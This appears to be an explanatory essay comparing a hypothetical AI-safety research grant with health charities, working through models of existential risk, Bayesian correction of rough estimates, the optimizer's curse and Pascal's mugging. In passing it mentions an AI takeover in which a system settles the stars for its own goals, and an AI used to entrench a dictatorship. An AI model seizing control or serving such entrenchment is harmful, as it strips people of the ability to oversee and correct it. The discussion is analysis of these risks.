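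Multiplying a risk reduction by 10^14 lives assumes that those people will live if humanity gets through the present danger. Thorstad asks what happens if later centuries are dangerous too. In a simple model that Toby Ord introduced and Thorstad developed, humanity gains a value v in every century it survives and faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, which makes the expected value of the future

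v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century's v and still has a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of it, which together make v/r. The project is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v.

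The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. If v, the value of one century of human life, is ten billion lives, the expected future contains 40 billion lives at a risk of 20% per century and 990 billion at a risk of 1%. In both cases, a project that cuts this century's risk by a hundredth of its level is worth 100 million lives. A higher risk gives the project more danger to remove, but it also means that the people it saves will probably not have many descendants. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v.

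When only present people count, the value of removing a fixed share of the risk is proportional to the baseline risk, but in Thorstad's model a higher baseline doesn't increase that value. If the donor instead knows the absolute reduction, a, its value is a × v/r, so a higher risk in every century makes the project worth less. Thorstad observes that people who argue for this work by insisting that humanity is in great danger may be strengthening the case against it.

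Under the earlier chain of guesses, the example grant reduces existential risk by 0.05 basis points. If the total risk from all causes is 20% in every century, that reduction is worth 250,000 lives, compared with 500 million under Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. The lower figure is still about six times the 41,000 lives counted among people alive today, and far more than the health charities would save.

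### Where the larger estimates go wrong

Thorstad's first objection concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time over a very long period. Bostrom's 10^16 lives are spread over a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, the risk must be below about 1.8 in a million in every century (Thorstad gives 1.6). He notes that many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. A seemingly minuscule improvement in cumulative risk may therefore require a huge fall in the risk per century, lasting for millions of years, which no research grant can achieve.

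The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk from everything the project doesn't address. Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century, which is one of their estimates, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

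If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, humanity probably won't survive to enjoy most of those future years, and the cost per year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also assume that the programme reduces the risk in every future century. When Thorstad limits the benefit to this century, the cost becomes $35,000 to $100,000, while the best health charities can save a year of life for about $100. He tries three estimates of the biological risk with a total risk of either 20% or 1%, and the programme is more cost-effective than the charities in only one of the six combinations.

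Thorstad's third objection is that estimates like these count the people Earth or the galaxy could hold rather than the people likely to be born. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66 and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe wipes out humanity. He doubts that groups with high birth rates will reverse the decline, because their birth rates are falling too. He also points out that technologies that make it easier to have and raise children, such as fertility treatment and washing machines, did not stop the decline.

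If 30 billion people are still to come, the example grant would save 150,000 future lives. But the population projection assumes a single birth rate for centuries, so it is much less reliable than the calculation makes it look. It also leaves out digital minds, which people could program to multiply, as Thorstad points out.

### The time of perils

A very large value comes back if the risk doesn't stay constant. The time of perils is the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming period. If the risk falls to a lower level, q, from the next century onwards, anyone who survives this century has a future worth v/q in total. An absolute reduction of a in this century's risk is then worth

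a × v/q.

This century's risk no longer shortens the future. A reader discussing Rethink Priorities' work on the subject cited Carl Shulman's guess that the long-run risk might be one in a million per century. At that risk, with ten billion lives per century, v/q is 10^16, which happens to be Bostrom's number. The table applies the assumed 0.05 basis points to each view of the future.

| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake | Lives the example grant saves | Reduction needed to match the health charities, in basis points |
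|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8.2 billion | 41,000 | 0.0024 |
| Birth rates stay low, with 30 billion people still to come | 3 × 10^10 | 150,000 | 0.0007 |
| 20% risk in every century | 5 × 10^10 | 250,000 | 0.0004 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 10^14 | 500 million | 0.0000002 |
| Time of perils, then one in a million per century | 10^16 | 50 billion | 0.000000002 |

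The figures in the first three rows differ by a factor of about six, and with any of them the donor still has to judge how well the research works. With either of the last two, almost any positive effect is enough to justify the donation.

The last row applies only if the risk falls a very long way, and soon. If it falls only to 1% per century, the grant saves 5 million lives instead of 50 billion. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries, including this one, a civilisation that survives the first has a 13% chance of surviving the rest. If it stays at 20% for fifty centuries, that chance is about 1 in 56,000, which removes most of the extra value.

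The risk must also stay low. Thorstad calls this a coordination problem between generations, because each would have to keep the risk tiny, mostly for people it will never meet, and no generation can punish a later one that stops trying. If one generation runs a 10% risk, a hundred thousand others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

Optimists usually expect either space settlement or AI to lower the risk. Tarsney (2022) argues in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes but much less from hostile AI or engineered diseases, which are probably the larger dangers. He adds that people a century ago could not have imagined most of the risks that worry us today, so new technology may bring new ones.

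The argument from AI suits the example grant better. A critic of Thorstad argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that a constant yearly risk makes sense for asteroids or nuclear war, because the danger continues for as long as humanity is exposed to it. Superintelligent AI may be more like a one-time risk. If nobody can build it, or if people build it and survive the transition, that danger may be over. A well-behaved system more powerful than any rival might then suppress the other dangers too. Nobody has evidence that such a system is likely. But if it is possible, helping humanity through the transition also helps to end the time of perils, unlike a grant for pandemic preparedness.

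Grilo argues that preventing extinction in the next few decades makes the worst outcomes less likely, but doesn't necessarily make astronomically good ones much more likely. Humanity might survive only to reach a slightly better outcome, such as dying out a little later. Grilo compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which could in principle have travelled millions of kilometres in ten minutes but is probably still in the house.

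A reader called finm replied with the case of a healthy 22-year-old trapped on a desert island, who can escape only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. Surviving that week restores decades of life expectancy rather than adding a few days, because the danger was confined to the week. Grilo's pen is a good comparison if humanity is frail in general, but the raft is a better one if humanity faces a single unusual danger. The disagreement therefore depends on whether humanity is in a time of perils, and Grilo presupposes an answer by assuming that the benefit declines exponentially as futures get better.

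### Growth through space and events that cancel the benefit

Thorstad's simple model gives every century the same value. Tarsney lets the value grow as civilisation spreads to other stars, but also allows for later events that cancel the effect of what people do today. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that a project saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, and from then on saving humanity would have made no difference. Tarsney calls both nullifying events. If they occur at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt).

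He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Global health programmes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity is still here in a thousand years by p. Its expected value is

p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × number of stars settled by year t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where t starts a thousand years from now and runs until the last stars burn out. Earth produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, about as much as today, and each settled star adds 300 million. Settlement spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars in a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so value grows roughly with t³.

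To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise that chance by p = 2 × 10^-14. He thinks this figure is far too pessimistic, but chooses it to make the long-run case hard to establish.

The table shows the value of the existential-risk work as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

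| Nullifying events per year | With space settlement | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, the long-run work has the higher expected value if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. If humanity never leaves Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012 per year, or about one event every 80 million years. Tarsney finds the first threshold plausible but far from certain, and the second extremely demanding. The settlement column rises steeply as r falls because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is proportional to 1/r⁴. Over much of the range, an event rate ten times lower makes the future worth about ten thousand times as much.

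Thorstad objects that settlers would stay on each planet for a time before moving on. If they need a thousand years to fill one before they travel the five light-years to the next, the frontier advances at only 1/200 of the speed of light. The long-run work is then the better choice only if r is below 0.0000145 per year, or about 0.145% per century.

For the example grant, p matters more than any of this. A reduction of 0.05 basis points for $10 million is 5 × 10^-7 per $1 million, which is 25 million times Tarsney's figure. If the grant raised the chance of surviving the next thousand years by that much, it would beat the health programmes even if humanity never left Earth and a nullifying event occurred every four years. The case for the grant depends heavily on space settlement and a very low r only if the donor accepts Tarsney's lower limit for p instead of the 0.05 estimate.

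### Comparing twenty futures

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, which Muñoz Morán wrote for Rethink Priorities, extends the model of Ord, Thorstad and Tom Adamczewski. It combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of value over time. Risk can stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, fall and then rise again for a second dangerous period, or decay gradually. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, grow with the square or the cube of time, or grow quickly and then level off.

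For each of the twenty combinations, he calculates the value of reducing the risk by 0.01% of its existing level, rather than by one basis point. The example grant removes the same share of AI risk, but a smaller share of total risk if there are other dangers. He also varies persistence, which is how long the reduction lasts.

If risk and value are both constant, the reduction in risk can be worth as little as one ten-thousandth of a year of the present world. With a time of perils followed by cubic growth, it can be worth two billion such years. When persistence is the same in every scenario, the largest value is still about 100 million times the smallest. The growth assumption accounts for most of this difference. Under a time of perils, the reduction is 11 million times as valuable with cubic growth as with constant value, while adding a second dangerous period lowers its value by only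 about a quarter.

The lower end matches Thorstad's f × v, with a year in place of a century. Eight billion people living for a year, divided by ten thousand, is about 800,000 years of life. With the same $10 million, the health charities would add about 120,000 years, if each of the 2,000 children they save gains 60. The example grant therefore adds more years of life even in the worst of these cases, provided that it removes the full 0.01% of total risk for at least a year. If AI is only a quarter of the total risk, the grant still adds more years than the charities, but less than twice as many.

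How long an intervention's effects last can change the results by a factor of up to 30. Muñoz Morán suspects that few interventions have effects that last more than 50 years, partly because somebody else would probably have done the same thing before long. In the donor's case, the right period to use runs until another group would have made the discovery, or until advanced AI arrives and the discovery either helps or doesn't.

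One reader pointed out that even the optimistic scenarios assume an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year after the time of perils. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is about 1 in 10^43. With Shulman's figure of one in a million per century, it would be 99%. Muñoz Morán agreed that a tiny long-run risk might be more realistic, though he had no strong intuition about whether risk would fall or rise.

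### Why the most optimistic model decides

None of these people claims to know which model is right. The usual response is to assign each model a probability and take the weighted average, which is also the main reply to Thorstad. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, its author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% felt too low.

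Suppose the donor accepts 5% for a time of perils that ends after this century, with a risk of one in a million per century afterwards, and gives the other 95% to a constant risk of 20%. The example grant is worth 50 billion lives in the first case and 250,000 in the second. The average is

0.05 × 50 billion + 0.95 × 250,000 ≈ 2.5 billion.

The constant-risk model has a 95% probability but contributes about one ten-thousandth of the average. If the donor assigned lasting safety a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 5%, the average would still be 50 million. The two models would contribute equally only if the probability of lasting safety were about five in a million.

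The same thing happens whenever the possible futures differ in size by much more than their probabilities do. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies their restricted estimate by 100. People who think a scenario is unlikely may give it a probability of 1% or one in a million, but hardly anyone feels justified in giving it 10^-20. A future 10^20 times as large as the others therefore dominates the result, however carefully the modeller has estimated the rest.

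Tarsney shows that small probabilities of favourable assumptions are enough to make the long-run work worth more than the health programmes. He gives space settlement one chance in 1,000 and, if it happens, gives one chance in 1,000 to a rate of nullifying events no higher than one in a million per year. Even with pessimistic assumptions about everything else, the long-run work is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Adding a one in a million chance of vast populations of simulated minds around each star raises this to about 160 billion times. Almost all of that value comes from the case where all three assumptions hold, to which he gives one chance in a trillion, on top of the tiny p. He describes the result as robust if one simply maximises expected value, but worries that it may rest on fanaticism, the willingness to let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh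 everything else.

Thorstad's corrections can't change the recommendation from this kind of averaging unless he is nearly certain of them. The same would be true of any finite estimate, so this isn't much of a criticism of the corrections. It does make the average a poor guide to how much anyone has learned. A donor who replaced a guess of 5% with a careful estimate of 2% would have learned something, but the recommendation would be exactly the same.

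Uncertainty alone doesn't produce the effect, though. If the donor is sure that the risk is the same in every century but has no idea whether it is 20% or one in a billion, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v in both cases, so the average is also f × v. The expected value is huge only if the later risk could be low when the present risk is high, or if the project removes a fixed absolute amount of risk even in a world that was already very safe. A donor who assigns a 5% probability to "a safe, long future" should therefore ask whether the grant makes that future more likely or humanity would have reached it anyway.

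The averaging can also work against the grant. If safety research might make a catastrophe more likely in exactly those worlds where the future is longest, that potential loss gets the same enormous multiplier as the potential gain. Thorstad adds that people who overlooked background risk, birth rates and the difference between one century and ten million have probably overlooked other things. Averaging over the models people have thought of does not account for those omissions.

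### Whether the future would be good

So far every future life has counted as a gain. Greaves and MacAskill assume that future people will, on average, have lives of clearly positive welfare. If the donor gives a 60% chance to a good future and a 40% chance to one that is equally large and as bad as the first is good, the expected value of survival is only a fifth of its value if a good future were certain. If the bad future were one and a half times as bad as the good one is good, the expected value would be zero. The number of future people doesn't affect whether the expected value is positive or negative, but the more people there are, the more is lost by getting the sign wrong.

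AI complicates the comparison, because extinction might not leave the universe empty. In the standard account of an AI takeover, the system settles the stars in pursuit of its own goals, and Greaves and MacAskill think the AI systems living there could have moral status. Grilo thinks AI would very probably be a suitable successor to humanity. If its civilisation would be worth 80% as much as ours, the long-run loss from human extinction would be a fifth of what it would be if nothing replaced us. If the successors suffer, the loss is larger than the usual calculation implies. In either case, the example grant would still save the lives of 41,000 people alive today.

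A donor might therefore try to improve the future rather than make it more likely to exist. Greaves and MacAskill gave one reason in 2021. An authoritarian leader who controlled the first superintelligent AI could use it to prevent any rebellion, then hand power to a system that never dies and keeps the leader's ideology in place. Billions of people might live under that regime, so estimates of extinction risk would not include the harm.

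MacAskill developed this line of thought in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published in 2025. He separates the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does, and argues that the second may have much more room for improvement. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, but the future if it survives is on average only 20% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 18% of the best possible. Eliminating the extinction risk would raise it to 20%. Raising the average quality of surviving futures from 20% to 25% instead would raise it to 22.5%, a gain more than twice as large.

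The comparison depends on how much present choices can permanently affect the quality of the future. Tarsney suspects that reforms to values and institutions are easy to undo, and that later generations would often make them anyway, so their effects should fade sooner than those of preventing extinction. The entrenched dictatorship is the main exception, because AI could make it permanent. Nobody has measured the cost of improving the future by five percentage points, and success is harder to define for that goal than for survival.

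For the example grant, the two aims can conflict. Research that makes AI systems reliably obey whoever operates them may lower the risk of extinction but also make it easier for a small group to take permanent control. If the programme lowers the extinction risk by 0.05 basis points and raises the risk of a lasting dictatorship by the same amount, it still saves 41,000 present lives in expectation. It also improves the long-run future only if a world under that dictatorship would be better than extinction.

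## Correcting a rough estimate for its own error

The estimate that the example grant would save 41,000 people now alive comes from multiplying four guesses. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that a donor should adjust such an estimate even if calculations like it are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average though any one of them may be far out. The donor already has some idea of how much good projects usually do, called a prior, and should move the estimate towards it. The rougher the estimate, the further it should move. Statisticians call this a Bayesian adjustment.

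### Combining an estimate with a prior

Karnofsky's everyday example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by its readers' scores. In 2011 its formula added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored about 4.88. The site gave no reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed it had once used a higher number, and that little-known beers overtook the famous ones when the site lowered it.

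Charity estimates don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky measures their reliability by the size of their likely error. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

corrected estimate = (m/σ₀² + x/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ²),

where m is the mean of the prior and σ₀ its standard deviation, x is the estimate, and σ is the standard deviation of its error. This is an average of m and x, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance, the square of the standard deviation.

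If a prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10 has an error with standard deviation 1, the two get equal weight and the corrected estimate is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10 instead, the estimate gets a hundredth of the prior's weight, and the corrected estimate falls to 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1.

Karnofsky then lets the error grow with the claim, so that an estimate of X has an error of X. The formula becomes

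(X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1),

which is just under 1/X when X is large. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so wilder claims count for less. Karnofsky offered this as an answer to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about a stranger who demands money by threatening an unimaginably large harm.

He also used the formula to criticise people who multiply a suspicious estimate by a small number and think they have been cautious. Someone who gives an estimate of one million a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values it at 100, whereas the formula gives one millionth.

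### The same correction on a logarithmic scale

These results depend on the bell curve, which suits quantities that vary additively. Under Karnofsky's prior, a project ten standard deviations better than average is practically impossible. The curve is also symmetrical, so after the correction, a project with a very rough estimate of enormous benefit is almost as likely to do great harm as great good. That is implausible for a search for dangerous asteroids, which will probably either help or achieve nothing.

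In a comment on GiveWell's post, Toby Ord agreed that rough estimates need correcting, but thought the right distribution for extreme cases was neither normal nor log-normal. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by ten. Ord considered it a useful approximation for health programmes in poor countries, though it leaves out programmes that do harm.

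Karnofsky mentioned that his method also works on logarithms, but he did not show the results. Suppose someone estimates that a project is 10,000 times as good as the typical project, with an error of two orders of magnitude. The true figure could easily be 100 or a million. On the logarithmic scale, the typical project is 0 and the estimate is 4. If the prior has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the estimate gets a weight of 0.5² / (0.5² + 2²), or 5.9%. The corrected logarithm is 0.235, which makes the project 1.7 times as good as the typical one.

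That is the median. Expected value uses the mean, which is higher because it includes small chances of very large values:

mean = median × 10^(1.15τ²),

where τ² is the remaining variance in squared orders of magnitude, equal to σ₀²σ² / (σ₀² + σ²). The table shows the results for three priors.

| Standard deviation of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Corrected median, as a multiple of the norm | Corrected mean, as a multiple of the norm |
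|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 53 |
| 2 | 100 | 20,000 |

With the widest prior, the corrected mean is twice the original estimate of 10,000. The correction raises the estimate because this prior already implied that the average project is about 40,000 times as good as the typical one. Learning of the estimate therefore halves the expected value, to about 20,000. A donor who finds such a prior absurd has a reason to choose a narrower one.

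For the example grant, suppose the donor's prior is that a typical $10 million research programme saves 200 lives, a tenth of the 2,000 that the health charities would save. Suppose also that the estimate of 41,000 lives, about 200 times the prior, has an error of two orders of magnitude. If the prior has a spread of one order of magnitude, the corrected median is 580 lives and the mean is 4,800. The grant then has only about a 27% chance of doing more good than the charities, but its expected value is more than twice as high. If the spread is half an order of magnitude, the mean is 510 lives and the donor should choose the charities. No data exist for calculating the right spread.

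David Barry, another reader of the 2011 post, found similar sensitivity in global health. He took an estimate that charities treating a parasitic disease could save a life for $100, and assumed this put them at the edge of the best 5% of charities. A typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, but $260 if it varies by a factor of ten. Barry thought this might explain why GiveWell was more sceptical than Giving What We Can, another group that recommended charities. He later noticed that he had calculated only the prior, and that the $100 estimate also needed correcting.

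### How fat tails change the result

The shape of the prior matters most for very large claims. Suppose a claim becomes a hundred times larger and its error grows in proportion. In Karnofsky's original version, the corrected value falls to about a hundredth of what it was. With a log-normal prior, the corrected value becomes ten times larger if the prior and the error each have a spread of one order of magnitude.

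Suppose the prior follows a power law in which, for any level of value, projects at least ten times that good are a tenth as common as projects at least that good. This distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average. If the estimate's error is one order of magnitude, the corrected mean is about a fourteenth of any large claim. If a large claim grows a hundredfold, so does its corrected mean, and however large a claim is, the correction doesn't make it negligible.

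The correction matters a great deal when the estimate counts future generations. If a time of perils is followed by a risk of one in a million per century, the uncorrected estimate for the example grant is 50 billion lives. With the log-normal prior centred on 200 lives, a spread of one order of magnitude and an error of two orders of magnitude in the estimate, the corrected mean is about 80,000. But 50 billion is more than eight standard deviations above the centre of the prior, which represents the donor's typical programme, so a donor who chose this prior had practically ruled out such a result before seeing any argument for it. Someone who gives a long, safe future even a 1% chance can't honestly hold that prior. The correction therefore doesn't settle the dispute about the time of perils, because the donor has to take a position on it when choosing the prior.

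### The optimizer's curse

A donor who compares many projects and funds the one with the highest estimate has a further reason to distrust that estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen project will usually be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose two research programmes would each remove 0.05 basis points of risk, and each estimate is equally likely to come out at 0.03 or 0.07. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 0.07 three-quarters of the time. The donor picks the higher one, so the average estimate for the chosen programme is

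0.75 × 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.06,

a fifth too high. The general proof is short. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best project, which is right on average, and the project the donor chose can't be better than the best one.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

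Real differences between the options reduce the problem, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. If three options are two standard deviations apart, the donor picks the best one 92% of the time but still overestimates it by 0.21 standard deviations. The original paper reported an overestimate of only 0.05 because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler later corrected (2007).

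Errors that all the options share don't produce the curse. Estimates for AI research programmes tend to use the same guess about how likely an adopted discovery is to prevent a catastrophe. If that guess is too high, it inflates the estimate for every programme but doesn't change their ranking. The guess matters much more when the donor compares AI research with bed nets, because the estimate for bed nets doesn't use it.

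The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a donor affected by the curse may still make a good decision but expect too much from it. He compares the curse to the winner's curse, where the company that wins a contract by bidding the lowest price has probably underestimated its costs.

Donors can choose the wrong project when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal models 30 projects whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. Fifteen are "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and fifteen are "speculative", with errors of 200. A donor who funds the project with the highest estimate picks a speculative one 93% of the time, and it is usually the wrong choice. The donor would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative projects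 and funding the grounded one with the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same kind of Bayesian adjustment that Karnofsky later recommended. With a prior mean of zero, the donor multiplies each estimate by

(spread of true effects)² / ((spread of true effects)² + (spread of errors)²).

The factor is 0.8 for the grounded projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded project's to rank equally with it. After this correction, the donor chooses a grounded project about 90% of the time, and the choice between the two types is right about 75% of the time. The corrected estimate for the chosen project is as likely to be too low as too high.

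The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that speculative projects vary no more in their true effects than grounded ones. If their true effects had a standard deviation of 400 lives, the same correction factor of 0.8 would apply to them, and the donor would often be right to prefer them. Many people who fund AI safety do expect true effects to vary widely, with most projects achieving little and a few mattering enormously. titotal accepts that a long tail in the true effects weakens the curse. However, a long tail in the errors strengthens it, and nobody has observed either distribution for AI safety research.

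### When nobody knows the errors

Chris Smith, who once had main responsibility for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, thinks this ignorance keeps the formal remedy from working. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that Bayesian adjustment may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and measured results for those projects. Donors rarely have such records. He argues that they solve a hard problem on paper by assuming knowledge they lack, and that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

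Smith's objection also covers Karnofsky's version. Karnofsky had said that his brain draws on many kinds of past experience to reach a prior, and that writing it down would lose much of that information. Smith replies that anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, however poor their reasons for choosing that prior. If Karnofsky usually can't describe his, Smith argues, he is doing ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is. Smith recommends favouring projects that look good under several different models, and funding some projects whose results will show whether the models work.

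Defenders of the correction reply that anyone who funds the speculative project has in effect chosen a prior. Smith's own recommendations are also subject to the optimizer's curse. If a donor tests a hundred projects against five models and funds whichever passes the most tests, some projects will pass partly by luck.

The proof that Bayesian adjustment removes the expected disappointment also assumes that the prior is correct. A donor with a badly mistaken prior can make the corrected ranking worse than the original. Ben-Haim asks of the required probability distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?" His alternative does without them. The donor sets a minimum acceptable result and prefers the option that could suffer the largest error and still reach it:

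robustness = (estimate − minimum) / typical error.

Suppose the minimum is 1,000 lives, the health charities' estimate of 2,000 has a typical error of 500, and the grant's estimate of 41,000 has a typical error of 41,000. The charities score 2 and the grant scores just under 1, so the donor chooses the charities. If the minimum is 5,000 lives, the charities' estimate falls below it, and the grant is the only candidate. The donor no longer needs a prior, but has to choose a minimum and still has to guess the size of the errors.

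titotal reports that GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, because of these difficulties. It relies on close scrutiny and on particular discounts, such as its 87% cut to the main trial result on deworming. titotal doubts that this is enough, since two programmes that have had the same scrutiny can still differ greatly in how uncertain they are, but also accepts that a correction with badly chosen inputs could make matters worse.

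Smith is right that the formula can't supply information the donor doesn't have, but the donor can still use it to find which belief would change the decision. For the example grant, with a prior centred on 200 lives and an error of two orders of magnitude, the expected values are equal when the prior has a spread of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. The grant is the better choice if the donor thinks that more than about a third of such programmes are at least 6.6 times better or worse than the typical one. This is still a judgement, but people who have reviewed many research programmes can discuss it.

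### Recognising an estimate that needs correcting

Karnofsky looks at how much of the variation between estimates could come from error. Estimates of how much $10 million of AI safety work would reduce existential risk range from 0.00001 to 5.6 basis points, mostly because their assumptions differ. This range spans nearly six orders of magnitude, so an error of two orders of magnitude in any one estimate seems plausible.

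He also gives more weight to a conclusion that several unrelated lines of analysis support. With his original prior, the formula reduced a single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 to about 0.1. Raising the answer to 5 would take a hundred such estimates, averaging 10 and with independent errors. Ten spreadsheets that contain the same guess about how often safety research prevents a catastrophe don't have independent errors, so they count as much closer to one estimate than to ten.

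Another warning sign is an estimate that keeps falling as people examine it. Karnofsky wrote that the more GiveWell investigated a cost-effectiveness figure, the more unjustified optimism it usually found. A donor can test for this by asking someone who has not seen the top-ranked estimate to recalculate it from scratch. The original estimate ranked first partly because its errors were favourable. The new one was not selected that way, so it gives a fairer idea of what to expect if the two people's errors are independent.

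The donor should also check whether the estimate already includes a correction. titotal warns against adding a general adjustment to GiveWell's deworming figure, because the 87% cut already allows for a lucky trial result. Likewise, if the donor put the chance that an adopted discovery prevents a catastrophe at 0.1% because most research disappoints, moving the final answer towards a pessimistic prior would count the same doubt twice.

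### Whether judgement suffers from the same curse

A donor who gives up on the spreadsheet and funds whichever project seems best is still choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates. Smith describes someone who feels that a group is worth funding because the problem is very important and the group needs only a little money and has some small chance of solving it. If this person funds whichever of many groups gives them the strongest such feeling, they will often choose one that made too good an impression. titotal argues that relying on a gut feeling makes the curse worse because it adds another way for the ranking to be wrong.

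That is true if intuition is less accurate than the model, but the curse depends on the size of the errors, not on whether the estimate is numerical. A grantmaker who has watched hundreds of research projects succeed and fail may judge a new one more accurately than one could with a chain of four guesses. Karnofsky relied on this kind of experience for his prior, though he admitted that trusting one's gut can be an excuse to believe what one wants.

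Relying on judgement makes the disappointment harder to notice. A grantmaker who funds the ten most impressive proposals out of two hundred should expect them to do worse, on average, than expected, but can't tell how much worse without a record of what each was expected to achieve. Comparing written forecasts of papers published or researchers trained with the results a few years later would show how large the grantmaker's errors are. Smith says donors lack such records, but even a grantmaker who doesn't use quantitative models could collect them.

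## Deciding when a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 lives, Bostrom's figure for the people who could still live on Earth. The expected value of the gamble is

10^-9 × 10^16 = 10 million lives,

which is 10,000 times as many as the certain option would save. But the gamble has a 99.9999999% chance of saving nobody, and the donor would have to repeat it about 700 million times to have an even chance of succeeding once.

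*Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introductory essay, gives a milder example. One charity saves one person for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is ten in expectation. This gamble differs from a one-in-a-billion gamble only in the size of the numbers, so a donor who would take the first but not the second has to explain what changes in between.

### Pascal's mugging

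The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill a vast number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The number is far too long to write out but takes only a few symbols to define. A claim plausibly becomes less likely as it gets more complicated, but the stranger can make the number enormously larger while barely complicating the threat. However small a probability the victim gives the threat, the stranger can choose a number large enough to outweigh it. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he couldn't state a principle that justified refusing. He worried that an AI built to act strictly on expected-value calculations would have no reason to refuse.

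Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retold the story as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance of repayment at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected repayment is therefore 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over.

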